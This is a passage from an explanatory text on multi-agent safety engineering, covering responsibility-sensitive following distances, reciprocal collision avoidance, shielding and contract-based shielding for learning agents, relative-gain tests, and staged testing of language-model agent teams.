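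Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, sets out the rule for one car following another. If the rear car's speed is $v_r$ and the front car's is $v_f$, the gap must be greater than

$$v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

or greater than zero if this is negative. The worst case is that the front car brakes as hard as possible, at a rate $B$, while the rear car accelerates at a rate $a$ for its whole response time $\rho$ and then brakes comfortably at a rate $b$. The first three terms are the distance the rear car travels before stopping, and the last is the distance the front car travels. Hasuo's proof uses the fact that if $b$ is smaller than $B$, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops. The rule keeps the gap positive at both moments, so the cars never touch.

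*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of moving systems, to prove that this part of the model has no collisions along the direction of travel. It also translates the model into code in a way that preserves the proof.

The guarantee does not weaken as a line of cars gets longer. Hasuo's sample values let a car brake comfortably at 4 metres per second squared, while the car behind allows for braking at 8. A car that responds correctly therefore never brakes harder than the car behind allows for. Swings in speed may still grow along the line, but they cannot cause a collision as long as every car keeps its distance and the assumptions hold.

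The drawback is the large gap needed between cars. With the sample response time of 0.3 seconds and acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, two cars travelling at 50 mph need to be about 41 metres apart. That limits a lane to about 1,940 cars an hour, even ignoring the length of the cars. The full-size sedan in Gunter and colleagues' road tests had a sensor delay of 0.95 seconds, which would raise the distance to about 64 metres. At that speed, the sedan's shortest time gap covers only 18 metres, plus a fixed distance.

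### Sharing a dodge

Two robots that meet head-on can fail by dodging too much. Suppose they will miss each other only if their sideways speeds differ by at least 1 metre a second. If each assumes that the other will carry straight on, both dodge by the full 1 metre a second. Each then sees the other moving aside, concludes it no longer needs to dodge, and returns to its original course.

Reciprocal collision avoidance prevents this by making each robot responsible for half of the change. If the difference in speed is too small to avoid a collision, each robot makes up half of the shortfall. If the difference is larger than necessary, each robot reduces it by at most half of the excess.

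| Step | Difference if both dodge fully (m/s) | Difference if each does half (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

The mathematics is the same as for several agents that correct one shared error at once.

The rule assumes that both robots use it, see each other's position and speed accurately, choose compatible directions and can change speed almost at once. If the other robot never dodges, the difference grows to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and this growth may be too slow to prevent a collision. In a dense crowd, there may be no speed that satisfies the rule for every neighbour.

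### Shields for learning agents

A shield is a program that blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a safety violation. Before training starts, it uses a model of the system to identify the situations that still have a safe way forward, then allows only actions that keep the system in those situations. Agents can therefore explore without causing the accidents they would otherwise have to learn from.

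A central shield checks all the agents' actions together. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, tested one with pairs of agents that had to cross small mazes without colliding. The shield eliminated collisions on all four maps, and agents earned more reward with it on three of them. Without the shield, even high penalties for collisions did not guarantee an end to them, and on two maps some agents stopped trying to reach their targets.

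However, the researchers could not build a central shield for more than two agents on these maps, because the number of joint situations grows exponentially with the number of agents. They therefore divided each map into areas and gave each area its own shield. In two tests with four agents, this reduced collisions during training to zero, from about 207 in one test and 14,419 in the other. Agents sometimes had to wait at the borders, and the shields had to coordinate whenever an agent crossed a border.

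Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, gave each agent its own shield, which needs no communication at runtime. Their main example is a line of ten cars, nine of which agents control. A shield based only on the car ahead cannot exist without further assumptions, because the car behind might crash into the shielded car and leave it unable to move. Brorholt and colleagues therefore designed each shield on the assumption that the car behind will not crash into its car, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. These assumptions run in only one direction along the line, so the reasoning is not circular.

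Splitting the problem made the computation much faster. For three cars and a reduced range of distances, building a central shield took 78 minutes, while building the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full range, the central calculation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours.

The shielded cars had no safety violations in testing. Their best total following distance was 26,435, compared with 16,854 for cars trained with MAPPO and no shield, where lower is better. But the unshielded cars drove so close that they risked crashing. In a second test, ten connected chemical units had to avoid overflowing or running empty. Here the shielded agents also had the lower cost, 172 compared with 291. The shielded and unshielded agents used different training methods, so the shields may not explain the whole difference.

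The guarantees depend on the model being right. People also have to choose what each agent will promise, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art".

### When each agent has to rely on the other

A one-way chain of assumptions does not suit every system. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example with the same safety problem as the game in which two high levers lost 30 points. Either agent may go high, but not both. If each agent's shield must ensure safety whatever the other agent does, both shields must block the high action. The team is then safe but can never earn the reward for having exactly one lever high.

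If agent 2 promises in a contract always to stay low, agent 1 can safely go high. In other systems, each agent has to rely on the other's promise, so a program checks all the promises together. It starts with every possible situation and removes those where no combination of individually permitted actions keeps all the promises. Removing some situations can make others unsafe, so the program repeats this step until nothing changes. If the system's initial situation remains, the agents can keep all their promises indefinitely.

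In one test, two agents stand on plates to hold doors open while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back. An ordinary separate shield has to keep the runner out because either helper might step off its plate. If the helpers guarantee that they will stay until the runner reaches the goal, the runner can go through.

The researchers tested the method in six simulated environments. In three of them, no ordinary set of separate shields could enforce the chosen safety rule. Where ordinary shields did work, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using those shields, and came close to what a centrally controlled team earned. In the largest cases, the program examined up to 12,001 possible contracts and approved up to 390. The agents then tried the approved contracts during training to find which earned the most reward. They switched contracts only between runs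 so that they never mixed two.

Shields make agents from different teams interchangeable only if all of them were built for the same contract. Suppose one team's contract requires agent 2 to stay low and another's requires agent 1 to stay low. Either contract is safe if both agents follow it. But if agent 1 comes from the first team and agent 2 from the second, both are free to go high, and together they can cause the disaster.

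### Nudging one lever at a time

Many agents come without a contract or a reliable model, but an engineer can still look for dangerous coupling by adapting the relative gain. The engineer takes agent 1 off its lever, freezes the other levers, moves lever 1 slightly and records how far agent 1's quantity has moved once everything settles. The engineer then repeats the movement with the other agents active and divides the first result by the second to get a ratio they can interpret like a relative gain.

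This test should cover several operating points, because the shower's coupling changed with the boiler temperature. It is best done in simulation first, since a badly coupled system might go out of control when the agents are active.

The standard relative gain assumes that agents hold their quantities constant, but learned agents may not. In Åström and Hägglund's plant, lever 1 keeps a third of its effect when agent 2 responds in proportion to its error with a gain of 0.5. The measured ratio is therefore 3, although the plant's relative gain is −1. The test applies only to these agents, so it would not reveal a problem with a more aggressive replacement.

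A nonlinear agent may also react differently to small and large movements. Suppose agent 2 ignores errors of up to 1 unit and corrects anything beyond that. If the engineer raises lever 1 by 0.5, agent 2 does nothing and $y_1$ rises by 0.5, so the ratio is 1 and the coupling appears harmless. If the engineer raises it by 4, agent 2 lowers its lever by 3 to bring its error back to 1, and $y_1$ falls by 2, so the ratio is −2. The engineer should therefore try movements of different sizes in both directions, and repeat the trials if an agent chooses some actions at random.

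If the agents are still learning, the test result can become outdated. Suppose an update raises agent 2's gain from 0.8 to 1.2. The lasting effect of lever 1 then reverses, from 0.11 to −0.09. Agents may also learn from the nudges used in the test. The engineer can pause learning during the test, but then has to repeat the test after each significant update. Updating the agents one at a time makes it easier to tell which one caused a change.

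A negative ratio is a good reason to stop and investigate, but a positive one does not guarantee safety. The test compares settled results, so it would miss the growing errors in the four-loop mixing process, where the relative gains were perfect.

### Testing the whole system

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, recommends testing teams of language-model agents in stages. The agents first work in simple simulations, then in a realistic but isolated environment, then in a small pilot with extra human supervision, and finally in full use with monitoring. Each stage should confirm the previous stage's findings before the agents gain more power to do harm.

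Simulations should include every agent as it will be deployed, with its tools, memory and instructions. Rewording an instruction can change how the whole team behaves, so testers should try several wordings with the same meaning. They also need to repeat each simulation, because the same starting point can lead to different results. Short tests may miss problems that develop as agents adapt to one another, and the extra supervision in a pilot can hide failures that will appear once supervision is reduced.

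Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor to account for differences between the simulation and real use. With a factor of 5, a measured rate of 1% becomes an estimate of 5%. This doesn't help when the simulation has no failures, because the estimate is still zero. They therefore advise deliberately creating difficult conditions instead of waiting for rare failures.

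A second report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes such conditions in more detail. Testers can make an agent unavailable, delay its replies, corrupt its messages or give the team contradictory information, and then measure whether the team contains the fault, recovers from it or makes it worse. Delaying replies would have been a useful test for the AWS programs. The report advises starting with a few agents and a limited set of actions, then adding more as confidence grows.

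Thorough joint testing soon becomes impractical. If each of ten agents has two versions in use, there are 1,024 possible teams. To be 95% confident that a team fails in fewer than 1% of runs, testers need about 300 runs without a failure. Testing every team under five operating conditions would therefore take about 1.5 million runs. Testing only pairs of agents would take far fewer runs, but it can miss failures that require three agents. For example, if each agent corrects 70% of a shared error at the same time, the error shrinks with any two agents but grows with any three.

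Rare failures are even harder to rule out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that self-driving cars would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that they cause a death less than once in a billion hours. Any change to the driving software could require another 30 billion miles. Reid and colleagues add that the agents in a team, and the links between them, can change after testing. Testers therefore tend to use simplified simulations, which may differ considerably from real use.

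Contracts can reduce testing. If all 20 agent versions have to meet the same contract, and that contract guarantees safety, testers can check each version against it instead of testing 1,024 teams. Joint tests can then focus on conditions that might break the contract's assumptions, such as a stuck lever, a late message or an overlooked shared resource.
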